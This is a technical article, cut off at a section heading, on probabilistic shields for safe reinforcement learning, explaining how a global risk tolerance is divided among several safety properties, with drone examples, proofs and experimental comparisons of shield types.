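# Composing Probabilistic Shields and Dividing a Risk Budget Among Safety Properties

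## Shields, violation probabilities and one tolerance for several properties

A shield is a run-time filter for a machine that chooses its own actions. It checks the possible actions against a mathematical model of the machine's surroundings and blocks the unacceptable ones. Engineers first used shields to correct reactive systems, which are controllers that respond continually to inputs. From about 2018, researchers applied them to reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent by trial, error and reward. An agent in training has to try actions before it knows their effects, and some of those actions do damage. A shield can prevent this damage both in training and in use, without access to the agent's inner workings.

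The first shields aimed to rule out the bad event, whereas a probabilistic shield lets it happen with a small, bounded probability. Most machines have several bad events to avoid, and designers often build a separate shield for each, with its own small allowance of risk. Together, these allowances must stay within the total risk the operator accepts, and how the designer divides that total determines how much freedom the agent keeps.

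### A drone with three rules

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the field using a delivery drone. Suppose a similar drone carries packages across a city grid, and wind sometimes pushes it off course. Its three rules are that it must not crash, enter a no-fly zone, or run out of battery before it lands.

The usual model for such a system is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state and, for every state s and action a, a known probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. A state of the drone might include its cell on the grid, its remaining charge and the position of other aircraft. The probabilities account for what the agent does not control, mainly the wind. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It may be random, and it may depend on the full history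 since take-off, not just the current state. Once the policy is fixed, every event has a definite probability.

For each property i the designer marks a set of bad states B_i. For crashes these are the states in which the drone shares a cell with a building or another aircraft. Write A_i for the event that the drone ever enters B_i. The violation probability of a policy π is then

P_π(A_i) = Pr_π(s_t ∈ B_i for some t ≥ 0),

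which computer scientists call a reachability probability.

Some rules concern a stretch of the flight rather than a single moment, such as a rule against spending more than three steps in a row in the ring around the no-fly zone. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, handle such rules with a monitor, a small automaton that reads the run as it unfolds and enters an accepting state as soon as the run breaks the rule. They pair every state of the MDP with every state of the monitor and mark a pair as bad if its monitor state is accepting. In the paired model, breaking the rule is the same event as reaching a bad state, so the same theory covers rules about single moments and rules about stretches. The method works whenever a violation shows within a finite stretch of the run and a finite automaton can recognise it. However, pairing enlarges the model, by up to five times for the ring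 rule, which needs a monitor with five states.

The word "ever" in the definition of A_i also needs care. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a tiny probability at every step will happen sooner or later if time is unlimited. Designers therefore often count only violations within a horizon of h steps, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery. For the drone, the natural horizon is one delivery flight.

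### How a designer computes a shield and where it sits

The starting point is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from each state, V_i(s). It satisfies

V_i(s) = 1 if s is in B_i, and otherwise V_i(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V_i(s′).

In words, the risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, and the safest policy takes the action with the lowest risk. These equations can have more than one solution (the constant 1 always solves them), and V_i is the smallest. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes the standard way to find it, which starts with 1 on the bad states and 0 elsewhere and applies the equations repeatedly. The values rise towards V_i from below, so a computation that stops early underestimates the risk. For a strict guarantee, the paper uses variants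 that return an upper bound instead.

A corner of the grid from Könighofer and colleagues illustrates the equation. The drone is in the cell just west of a building, with a southwest wind. If it flies east, it hits the building. If it flies north, it reaches an open cell with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into the building. If p is, for illustration, 0.95 and the drone can continue from the open cells without risk, the lowest crash probability beside the building is 0.05. From one cell further west, flying north carries no risk, while flying east brings the drone next to the building with probability 0.95, so its risk is at least 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A shield that tolerates no risk blocks this eastward move, but one with a threshold of 0.05 allows it.

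The simplest rule for a shield is to compare each action's risk with a fixed threshold. This limits the risk at each step but can fail to limit the risk over the whole flight.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a set of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a fallback if it is too risky. The fallback may be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced probabilistic shields, proposes using the safest action in states where every action is too risky. Goodall and Belardinelli instead train a second policy solely for safety and take the fallback from it.

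A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield is easier to attach to an existing system, but it can slow learning because the drone may carry out a different action from the one the agent picked, and the reward then belongs to the action carried out.

### Why designers accept some risk

In some states, no policy can reduce the risk to zero. Another aircraft may behave so erratically that a collision is possible under any policy, or a sensor or motor may fail. In such a state s, V_i(s) is above zero, so a shield with zero tolerance blocks every action.

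Even where zero risk is attainable, requiring it can greatly reduce the agent's reward, because the shield blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash just as it blocks one that is certain to crash. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would displace it. The demonstration compared shields with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over a horizon of 20 steps. Under the zero-risk shield, the drone learned to fly around a building, which was the longest route, and earned a lower final reward. Under the other two shields, it flew between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone, and it learned faster and earned more than it did without a shield.

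In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured the share of an agent's actions that a shield allows. They compared a zero-risk shield with one built from logged behaviour, which provably keeps the risk over the whole run within a chosen tolerance. The corridor is a grid of fifteen cells, some of them slippery, with a pit to avoid. The greedy agent pursues reward and ignores safety.

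| Model and agent | Violation probability with no shield | Allowed at zero risk | Allowed at tolerance 0.05 | Allowed at tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy agent | 0.125 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
| Drone delivery, greedy agent | 0.240 | 20.7% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Larger drone delivery, greedy agent | 0.912 | 16.0% | 25.6% | 74.3% |
| Drone delivery, random agent | 0.962 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

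In the corridor, the greedy agent falls into the pit in one run out of eight. An operator who accepts a risk of one in five needs no shield for that agent, yet the zero-risk shield blocks 98% of its actions. The last row shows that the random agent gains nothing from a larger tolerance, probably because this shield permits risky choices only after histories like those in its log, and a random agent rarely repeats a history. A variant that ignores history allowed 81.2% of the random agent's actions at the same tolerance of 0.2.

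The operator or a regulator has to set the tolerance, because mathematics can't determine how large it should be, as in an example from Jansen and colleagues of an autonomous taxi with a 0.5% limit on the probability of a collision. The limit holds only relative to the model, so if the model leaves out a crane, a shield computed from it will not steer the drone around the crane.

### The problem with several properties

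Let there be n properties with violation events A_1, …, A_n, and let Λ be the global tolerance, the largest probability the operator accepts that at least one of them is violated. The requirement is

P(A_1 or … or A_n) ≤ Λ,

and it must hold for whatever policy the agent brings, once the shield has made its corrections. For the drone, set Λ at 0.05. No real operator would accept trouble on one flight in twenty, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

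One way to meet the requirement is a joint shield. The designer builds one model of everything relevant to any of the rules and merges all the bad states into a single set. "At least one violation" is then an ordinary reachability event, so one shield with tolerance Λ can enforce the requirement. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much of the 0.05 to allot to crashes and how much to the battery. On a windy day the agent may use nearly all of it on crash risk, and on a calm day it may fly close to the no-fly zone.

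The alternative is a set of component shields, one per property, often computed from models of only part of the system. Each starts with a risk budget ε_i, its share of the global tolerance Λ, and has to keep P(A_i) ≤ ε_i. The combined shield allows an action only if every component allows it. The probability that at least one violation happens is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. It therefore stays within Λ if ε_1 + … + ε_n ≤ Λ and each component still keeps to its own budget while the others are also blocking actions. The drone's designer might choose 0.03 for crashes and 0.01 each for the no-fly zone and the battery.

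Component shields that tolerate no risk don't require dividing a risk budget, because their allowed risks add up to zero. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine such shields by intersecting their sets of allowed actions. They require only that the sets share at least one action in every state. With positive budgets, we must also determine whether the separate guarantees hold jointly and how much risk to allow for each property.

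### Why designers build the parts separately

Computing a separate shield for each property takes much less memory than computing one shield from a joint model. A shield computation needs a value for every state, and a joint model can have a state for every combination of its parts' states. Suppose the crash model tracks 1,000 positions of another aircraft relative to the drone, the no-fly model tracks 1,000 map cells, and the battery model tracks 1,000 combinations of charge and distance to the nearest landing site. The joint model then has 1,000³ = 10⁹ states. At eight bytes per value, one table of V takes eight gigabytes, not counting the transitions. The three separate models need 3,000 values, or about 24 kilobytes. A fourth property with 1,000 states would add 1,000 values to the separate tables but make the joint table 1,000 times larger.

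The product is an upper limit, because parts often share variables. On a fixed map, for example, the drone's cell determines its distance to the landing site. If the battery model combines 50 charge levels with 20 distances, the joint model can drop the distances and needs 5 × 10⁷ states, which is much less than the product but still far more than 3,000. Könighofer and colleagues say that current shielding methods can handle billions of states and expect that real applications may need far more.

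Jansen and colleagues faced this problem when building a shield to keep the player away from ghosts in the arcade game Pac-Man. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. They reduced this to about 10¹² by dropping everything that affects the score but not safety, mainly which dots the player has eaten. That was still too many, so they computed the shield piece by piece, with a ten-step horizon and a separate calculation for each ghost, on many models of about 10⁶ states. The largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. To combine the results for the ghosts, they assumed that being caught by one is statistically independent of being caught by another, which may not hold in other systems.

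Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches on a line of cars that must neither collide nor drift too far apart. For three cars, they stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the component shields took 3 seconds. A central shield can permit more behaviour, though, because it can coordinate the cars. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, study agents that see only part of their surroundings and describe a split much like the drone's, in which one part tracks fuel and another avoids collisions. Building shields in parts let them handle environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could. Both results concern shields that tolerate no risk,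 so they show how much computation the split saves but not how it affects a probability budget.

### Permissiveness and the remaining notation

Permissiveness is how much freedom a shield leaves the agent. Heck and colleagues say that a shield allows a policy if it never changes any of that policy's choices, and that one shield is at least as permissive as another if it allows every policy the other allows. This comparison is exact, but it cannot rank two shields when each allows a policy that the other blocks. The share of allowed actions, used in the table above, can always be calculated, but it depends on the agent. Heck and colleagues also prove that, for a tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that allows every safe policy and corrects every unsafe one.

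With component shields, permissiveness also depends on how the global tolerance is split. Suppose the drone starts one cell short of the cell beside the building, and flying east from the starting cell carries a crash risk of at least 0.0475. A crash budget of 0.03 rules out that move. If the designer gives crashes the whole global tolerance of 0.05, the crash shield can allow it, but the other two shields then have a risk budget of zero.

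| Symbol | Meaning | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| A_i | the event that property i is ever violated | crash, entry into the no-fly zone, empty battery |
| Λ | global tolerance: the largest accepted probability of at least one violation | 0.05 |
| ε_i | risk budget: the part of Λ that property i receives at the start | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 |
| V_i(s) | lowest violation probability for property i that any policy achieves from state s | 0.05 for crashes, beside the building |
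| q | budget level: the violation probability a shield may still spend from the present state onward | 0.03 for crashes at take-off |

A component's budget level starts at ε_i and can change at every step of the flight. A level below V_i(s) is never useful, because no policy can achieve a lower risk from state s. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attach such a number, called a "safety level", to each state and let the agent choose the level for every state it might reach next.

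## What a single probabilistic shield guarantees

A crash shield with a risk budget of 0.03 is useful to the drone's designer only if it keeps the probability of a crash over the whole flight at or below 0.03. The first probabilistic shields limited only the risk of each action, so the total risk could still exceed the budget as the agent took one risky action after another.

### Thresholds on single actions

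With one property to guard, the index i can go, and V(s) is simply the lowest violation probability that any policy achieves from state s. The risk of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

which is the violation probability if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible ever after. Jansen and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2018, compared this risk with the risk of the safest action in the same state. Their shield has a parameter δ between 0 and 1 and allows action a only if

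δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s).

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows every action. At δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the smallest available risk, such as 0.002 where the safest action carries 0.001, or 0.6 where it carries 0.3. The threshold is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit there would leave the agent with no allowed action. If the safest action carries no risk, then for any δ above zero the shield blocks every action with even a slight risk.

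Other designers use a fixed threshold and allow any action whose risk over the next h steps stays below it. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this type of shield to agents that learn the transition probabilities as they go. When no action meets the threshold, their shield allows those within a small margin of the safest. To keep the computation manageable, the shield is memoryless, meaning that its decisions depend on the present state and not on the risks the agent has already taken. They note that the agent may therefore reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.048 and the drone is one step west of the cell beside the building. Flying east carries a risk of 0.0475, provided the other cells the wind might blow the drone into are harmless,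 so the shield allows it. With probability 0.95 the drone then ends up beside the building, where even the safest action carries a risk of 0.05.

The larger trouble comes from repetition. As an illustration that comes from none of these papers, suppose the drone can always either hover, which is safe, or cut a corner, which crashes it with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it in the same situation. Cutting the corner has a risk of exactly 0.01, because the drone could hover from then on. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 therefore allows it at every step. An agent that cuts the corner h times in a row crashes with probability

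1 − 0.99^h,

which is 9.6% for 10 steps, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. Each single calculation is correct, but each assumes that the agent will take no further risk, and nothing in the shield holds the agent to that.

Jansen and colleagues warned that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation very likely. They suggested a stricter variant that allows an action only if the risk of a violation stays below a limit whatever the agent does afterwards. This variant may leave some states with no allowed action, and it may be too restrictive to be useful. They also described loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress, which moves it further from any fixed bound on risk.

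Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the probability of a violation over a whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a small model in which the agent must keep the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps to at most 0.1, which it does by taking a risky action B at most once. A shield with memory would allow B in the second state only if the agent had not taken it before. The article prefers to allow B there in any case, because a shield with memory penalises the agent for risks it has already survived, but it concedes that an agent taking B at every step will then break the requirement. Although a drone that has just got round a dangerous corner is in no worse a position than one that took the long way, the operator sets the tolerance at take-off for all the flights that might follow, including those that crash at the corner. Component shields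 with thresholds of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 on single actions therefore put no limit on the three violation probabilities, and the thresholds can't be added to give an overall bound of 0.05.

Threshold shields help in practice. Over 300 training games of Pac-Man in a small maze with one ghost, a shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the player won no games with or without a shield, though the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. A shield with a ten-step horizon could not stop several ghosts from encircling the player. In a second test, on forklifts in a warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%. These are large gains for a weak learner, but the designer could not have told the operator the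 violation probability in advance.

### Why the decision must depend on the past

Heck and colleagues aim to build shields that do bound the risk over the whole run. Their first example has three states in a row, which can be pictured as a drone flight with two legs and a landing. On each leg the drone can take a safe detour or a shortcut that crashes it with probability 0.1. The landing fails with probability 0.1 whatever the drone does. The risk tolerance, ε, is 0.2.

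With two detours the violation probability is 0.1, the lowest possible. One shortcut, on either leg, raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is within the tolerance. Two shortcuts raise it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds the tolerance. A fixed threshold of 0.2 fails because each shortcut on its own has a risk of 0.19, so the shield allows both. Forbidding the shortcut on the second leg would be safe but would needlessly keep a drone that took the detour first from using it. To avoid both mistakes, a shield has to check what the drone did on the first leg before deciding whether to allow the second shortcut.

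The shield also needs more information than the route flown, because many learning agents choose at random, with probabilities they have learned. Suppose the drone tosses a fair coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour on the first leg, then always takes the shortcut on the second. Its violation probability is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, again too high. If the coin comes up "detour", the drone flies the same route as a cautious drone, but the risk in the other branch still counts towards the total. Heck and colleagues therefore define the history as the sequence of states and actions together with the probabilities from which the agent drew each action. For an agent that never randomises, the route alone is enough.

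### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would be both safe and fully permissive. It is safe if every shielded policy has a violation probability of at most ε, and fully permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets this bound. At ε = 0 the classical shield has both properties, because a policy has zero risk exactly when each of its actions keeps the lowest achievable risk at zero, and the shield can check each action separately.

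Heck and colleagues prove that for every tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, some model admits no shield with both properties. Their model has five states: a start, two intermediate states s₁ and s₂, a good end and a bad end. The only action at the start leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each. In each of these, the agent has a careful action, which leads to the good end, and a reckless one, which leads to the bad end. The tolerance is 0.5, so a policy may be reckless in s₁ or in s₂ but not in both, since that would make a violation certain.

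Now give a shield the policy that is reckless in both states, and suppose the run reaches s₁.

- If the shield blocks the reckless action in s₁, it also blocks it for a second policy, which is reckless in s₁ and careful in s₂. The two policies have behaved identically so far, and the shield has no means of telling them apart. The second policy has a violation probability of 0.5 and meets the tolerance, so the shield is not fully permissive.
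- If the shield allows the reckless action in s₁, it must block the reckless action in s₂, or the violation probability will be 1. It then also blocks a third policy, which is careful in s₁ and reckless in s₂ and meets the tolerance as well.

Either way the shield lacks one of the two properties. The example extends to other tolerances by changing only the first step. For ε = 0.05, the first step can lead directly to the bad end with probability 0.025, to s₁ and s₂ with probability 0.025 each, and otherwise to the good end. The probability of reaching the bad end is then exactly 0.05 if the agent acts recklessly in one of s₁ and s₂, and 0.075 if it does so in both.

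More computing power would not help, because the shield lacks information. The tolerance applies to all the runs a policy could produce, and the shield observes only one. The argument would not apply to a shield that received the agent's complete policy before take-off, because it could evaluate that policy. But a learning agent changes its policy continually, and a shield must by definition work with any policy without seeing it in advance.

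### Two ways of keeping a tally

A shield can keep a record along the one run it observes and make an assumption about the others. Heck and colleagues offer two versions that make opposite assumptions.

The first is the optimistic shield. It keeps a tally of incurred risk, which measures how much more dangerously the agent has acted than the safest policy would have. After step t the tally is

r_t = Σ_k w_k · (Q(s_k, d_k) − V(s_k)), summed over k = 0, …, t.

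Here s_k is the state at step k and d_k is the agent's choice there, a probability for each action. Q(s_k, d_k) is the average of the risks Q(s_k, a) under that choice. The weight w_k is the probability of reaching this point along this route, given the choices made so far. The weight matters because the tolerance applies from the start of the run: a risk of 0.1 in a situation that arises in one run out of a hundred adds only 0.001 to the total. The shield allows a choice as long as

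r_t ≤ ε − V(s_0),

where s_0 is the starting state. Once a choice would push the tally past this limit, the shield removes the riskier actions from it and leaves only the safest.

In the three-state example, the limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Taking the shortcut with certainty on the first leg brings the tally to 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. A second shortcut would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the limit, so the shield correctly blocks it. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take the shortcut on the first leg has an average risk of 0.145 and brings the tally to 0.045, which the shield allows.

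The next step, which the paper does not work out, shows the weakness. If the toss led to the shortcut, the drone reaches the second leg with probability 0.45, and a shortcut there adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, bringing the tally to 0.0855. If the toss led to the detour, a shortcut on the second leg adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, bringing the tally to 0.09. The shield allows both shortcuts, and the violation probability is then 0.2305. Each branch stays under the limit because the calculation treats the other as perfectly safe. In the five-state model, the same flaw allows the reckless policy in both states, which makes a violation certain at a tolerance of 0.5.

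The optimistic shield guarantees that it never changes a policy that meets the tolerance, but its safety guarantee is weak. It ensures only that, at any point in a run, some safe policy could have made the choices observed so far. The policy actually in use may be a different one.

The pessimistic shield instead starts from the highest violation probability that any policy can cause, which is 0.271 in the three-state example. It tracks how much safer the agent has been than this worst policy, and it allows risky choices only when that margin reaches the difference between the worst case and the tolerance, here 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss would add only 0.0405 to the margin, so the shield blocks it and sends the drone on the detour. The detour adds 0.081, which exceeds 0.071, so the drone may then take the second shortcut, for a total violation probability of 0.19.

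This shield is safe for every policy because it assumes the worst about branches it does not observe. But it interferes whenever some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. In the five-state model it allows only careful actions, because a run that reaches s₁ doesn't show how the policy would act in s₂. Once the lowest and highest violation probabilities have been computed, both shields only need to keep a running total.

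### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is more restrictive than it has to be. In the five-state model, a shield that allows the reckless action in s₁ and forbids it in s₂ is still safe and allows more policies. It can't be made more permissive, since allowing anything further in s₂ would exceed the tolerance. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows everything it allows and more.

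A model usually has many saturated shields. In the five-state model, each number p between 0 and 1 gives a shield that allows the reckless action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂. All of these shields have a worst-case violation probability of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None is more permissive than another, because each allows some policy that the others block. Even a shield for a single property therefore divides risk, here between s₁ and s₂, which cannot both occur in the same run. A value of p near 1 suits an agent that gains much from the reckless action in s₁, but a designer who does not know the agent has no mathematical reason to prefer one p to another.

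Despite the impossibility theorem, saturated shields exist for every model and every tolerance. The proof for models with loops uses the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding such a shield. For a model without loops, a designer can list all the routes through it and compute a saturated shield by linear programming.

### Building a shield from behaviour

For larger models Heck and colleagues approach saturation step by step, guided by what an agent actually does. Their offline construction needs a log of histories with the choice that the agent made after each. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through the log in order. For each entry, the algorithm

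1. adds the logged choice, together with the choices that led up to it, to those the shield allows;
2. computes the worst violation probability that any policy can cause while using only allowed choices and acting as safely as possible everywhere else;
3. keeps the addition if this probability is at most ε, and discards it otherwise.

The second step works backwards from the longest histories. At each history the algorithm takes the allowed choice with the highest risk, and where the log ends it uses the lowest achievable risk V(s). The shield is safe at every stage, so the designer can stop at any time. If a log from the five-state model contains the reckless choice in s₁ and then the one in s₂, the algorithm accepts the first, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, and rejects the second, which would raise that risk to 1.

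With the opposite order it would accept s₂ and reject s₁. The order always matters, and low-value choices that enter early can use up risk that better ones would need later. Heck and colleagues suggest putting a second shield in front as a filter, to keep the algorithm from using tolerance on bad choices. They also prove that no decision on a logged entry needs revising, because some saturated shield is consistent with all these decisions.

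The online construction needs no log. In the first episode (one complete run of the task), the agent may take only the safest actions. After each episode, the algorithm uses the choices the agent proposed, including the blocked ones, to enlarge the shield for the next episode. The shield therefore always blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it on a given history.

Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield during an episode, and allowing a choice as soon as it passes the test, is unsafe even if every shield in the sequence is safe. In the five-state model, a run that reaches s₁ has used none of the tolerance, so the shield would allow the reckless action there, and it would do the same at s₂. The shield therefore has to divide the tolerance between the branches before the run starts. The guarantee holds for each episode separately, so at ε = 0.2 a shield that meets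 it may still allow an average of twenty violations in a hundred episodes.

### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four models: the corridor (15 states), a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone-delivery grids (1,859 and about 87,000 states). They tested three agents on each model: the greedy one, the random one and a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices. They ran each combination at three tolerances, mostly 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, in 50-step episodes. They built the offline shields from logs of a million steps.

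The comparison included an additive threshold shield, which allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed amount above that of the safest action. The differences are clearest for the smaller drone model with the greedy agent, at a tolerance of 0.2.

| Shield | Bound guaranteed | Violation probability | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.240 | 100% |
| Additive threshold | no | 0.240 | 100% |
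| Optimistic | no | 0.242 | 100% |
| Zero-risk | yes | 0 | 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0 | 20.7% |
| Offline, memoryless | yes | 0.054 | 23.9% |
| Online | yes | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Offline | yes | 0.200 | 65.6% |

The additive threshold shield blocked nothing here, but at the two smaller tolerances it allowed only 21.1% of the actions, hardly more than the zero-risk shield. It also switched between these extremes in several other models. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues always behaved like the zero-risk shield, because all four models have a policy with no risk. The small excess of the optimistic shield over the unshielded agent comes from simulation error.

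The optimistic shield failed most clearly with the random agent in the corridor. At a tolerance of 0.05 it allowed every action, and the agent fell into the pit in 73% of runs. Given how the tally is defined, this is probably because a random agent spreads its risk over a great many routes, each with a tiny weight, so the tally on any one of them hardly grows. At the other extreme, the pessimistic shield did not do noticeably better than the zero-risk shield in any of the 36 combinations.

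The offline and online shields fall in between. The online shield performed similarly to the offline one in most cases, so a designer can deploy it without collecting data first. Both are slower and use more memory than the zero-risk shield. On the smaller drone model, the online shield answered about 700 queries a second, compared with 2,700 for the zero-risk shield, and needed 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with 1.7. Those figures are acceptable for a drone that chooses an action a few times a second. The query rate fell as episodes grew longer, to about 300 a second at 200 steps.

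The new shields sometimes gain little, in some cases because of the agent. At a tolerance of 0.05, every shield in the comparison allows the greedy agent in the corridor 2.0% of its actions. This includes the optimistic shield, which never blocks a safe policy, so no safe shield could have done better for that agent.

In other cases the shield leaves tolerance unused. With the random agent on the larger drone model, the offline shield raised the share of allowed actions only from 76.2% to 76.6% at a tolerance of 0.2, and the violation probability was 0.074. On the smaller model, the shield allowed the same agent no additional actions and used none of the tolerance. The timid agent in the power-management problem needs no correction at that tolerance, since its unshielded violation probability is 0.063, but the offline shield still blocked 1.9% of its actions. The memoryless version, which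 decides by state and so applies what it learns on one path to every path through that state, blocked none. The additive threshold shield also allowed more actions than the offline shield in seven of the twelve combinations of model and agent at this tolerance while staying within it, though this could not have been guaranteed beforehand.

The weak results all arise because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a log covers few of them. A memoryless shield avoids this problem but cannot distinguish a drone that has already taken its shortcut from one that has not. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues falls between these two approaches. It keeps a strict bound by adding a single number, the budget level, to each state instead of the full history.

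## How a shield carries a risk budget from state to state

In the extended model of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, each state is a pair (s, q) of an original state and a budget level, and every run starts at (s_0, ε).

### The two rules

At a pair (s, q), the agent picks an action a, or a random mix of actions, and assigns a level q′(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. If the wind can carry the drone to either of two cells, the agent assigns a level to each and continues with the level of the cell the drone reaches. The shield accepts only choices that satisfy two rules.

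- Averaging rule: the average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the present level, so Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q. For a random mix, the average also runs over the actions in the mix.
- Floor rule: no next level lies below the lowest violation probability achievable there, so q′(s′) ≥ V(s′).

The floor rule already covers crashes. V is 1 on a bad state, so the rule sets the level there to 1, and a 2% chance of crashing on the next move takes 0.02 from the current level.

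A budget level can rise as well as fall. Under a fixed threshold of 0.048, the drone could fly towards the building and end up beside the wall, where even the safest action carries a risk of 0.05. A drone at budget level 0.048 can instead assign 0 to the harmless cells and 0.0505 to the cell beside the wall, because it reaches that cell with probability 0.95 and 0.95 × 0.0505 is just under 0.048. If it ends up beside the wall, the safest action then fits within its level. In exchange, the drone can take no further risk if the wind carries it elsewhere.

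In the flight with two legs and a landing, the drone starts at a level equal to the tolerance, 0.2.

- If it takes the detour, it is certain to reach the second leg and can keep its level of 0.2. The shortcut there has a risk of 0.19, so the shield allows it.
- If it takes the shortcut, it crashes with probability 0.1. The averaging rule requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.2, so the level on the second leg is at most 0.111. The shield blocks the second shortcut, with its risk of 0.19, and allows the detour, with its risk of 0.1.

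On the second leg, the shield needs no record of the first because the level already includes everything about it that matters for safety. The drone can use up the remaining risk budget by choosing its route at random. At level 0.111, it may take the second shortcut with probability 0.123 and the detour otherwise, which brings the violation probability of the whole flight to exactly 0.2.

The coin-toss strategy that the optimistic shield allowed fails under this shield. Tossing a fair coin between shortcut and detour on the first leg gives a crash probability of 0.05. If the agent submits the toss as a mix of the two actions, the level on the second leg is at most 0.15 / 0.95 = 0.158, which is too low for the agent to take the shortcut with certainty.

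### Why the bound holds

Let u_n(s, q) be the probability that a run starting at (s, q) reaches a bad state within n steps. The proof shows that u_n(s, q) ≤ q for every n, whatever the agent does within the rules.

1. For n = 0, the probability is 1 if s is bad, and then q is 1 too. Otherwise it is 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds for n, and s is not bad. The probability of reaching a bad state within n + 1 steps is the average of u_n over the possible next pairs (s′, q′). By assumption this is at most the average of the next levels, which the averaging rule keeps at or below q.
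3. As n grows, u_n(s, q) rises towards the probability of ever reaching a bad state, which is therefore also at most q.
4. The run starts at level ε, so its violation probability is at most ε.

The argument doesn't depend on the reward or on how much the agent has learned, so the bound holds from the first training episode. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the bound for policies that depend only on the current pair. The same induction covers policies with memory, because the averaging rule applies to each choice separately.

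This proof needs the floor rule only on bad states. On other states, the rule keeps the agent from getting stuck. As long as q ≥ V(s), the agent can take the safest action and set every next level to V(s′). The average of these levels is then V(s), which is at most q, so at least one choice always passes.

### No better safe policy is lost

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if V is exact, the best policy in the extended model earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. Any safe policy can be carried over to the extended model by setting each level to the probability that the policy causes a violation from that point on. By the definition of V, these levels are never below it. They also satisfy the averaging rule, because a policy's risk now is the average of its risks one step later. The shield therefore allows the policy, and its reward stays the same.

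The comparison includes policies that remember the whole run. The best safe policy may need memory because the reward in this setting is discounted (later rewards count for less), while a violation counts in full whenever it happens. The extended model has an optimal policy that looks only at the current pair, and an ordinary learning algorithm can search for it without handling any constraint.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues that some models have no shield that is both safe and fully permissive. Their shields observe only the agent's choices of action, whereas in the extended model the agent must also commit to levels in advance. In the five-state example, with a tolerance of 0.5, it must assign levels to s₁ and s₂ before the run splits, and the two levels can sum to at most 1. An agent that will act recklessly in s₁ assigns 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, which gives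 the shield information it would otherwise lack about the branch it does not observe.

The drawback is that an agent that outputs only actions cannot use the shield as it stands. A designer could add a default rule for the levels. One such rule, which follows from the definitions and is not in the paper, raises every next level by the same fraction of the distance from V(s′) to 1:

q′(s′) = V(s′) + λ · (1 − V(s′)), where λ = (q − Q(s, a)) / (1 − Q(s, a)).

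These levels average exactly q whenever the action's risk Q(s, a) is at most q and below 1. For the two-leg flight they are 0.111 and 0.2, as before. But the rule ignores reward when dividing the risk between branches, so the optimality result no longer applies.

### Why V must be approximated from above

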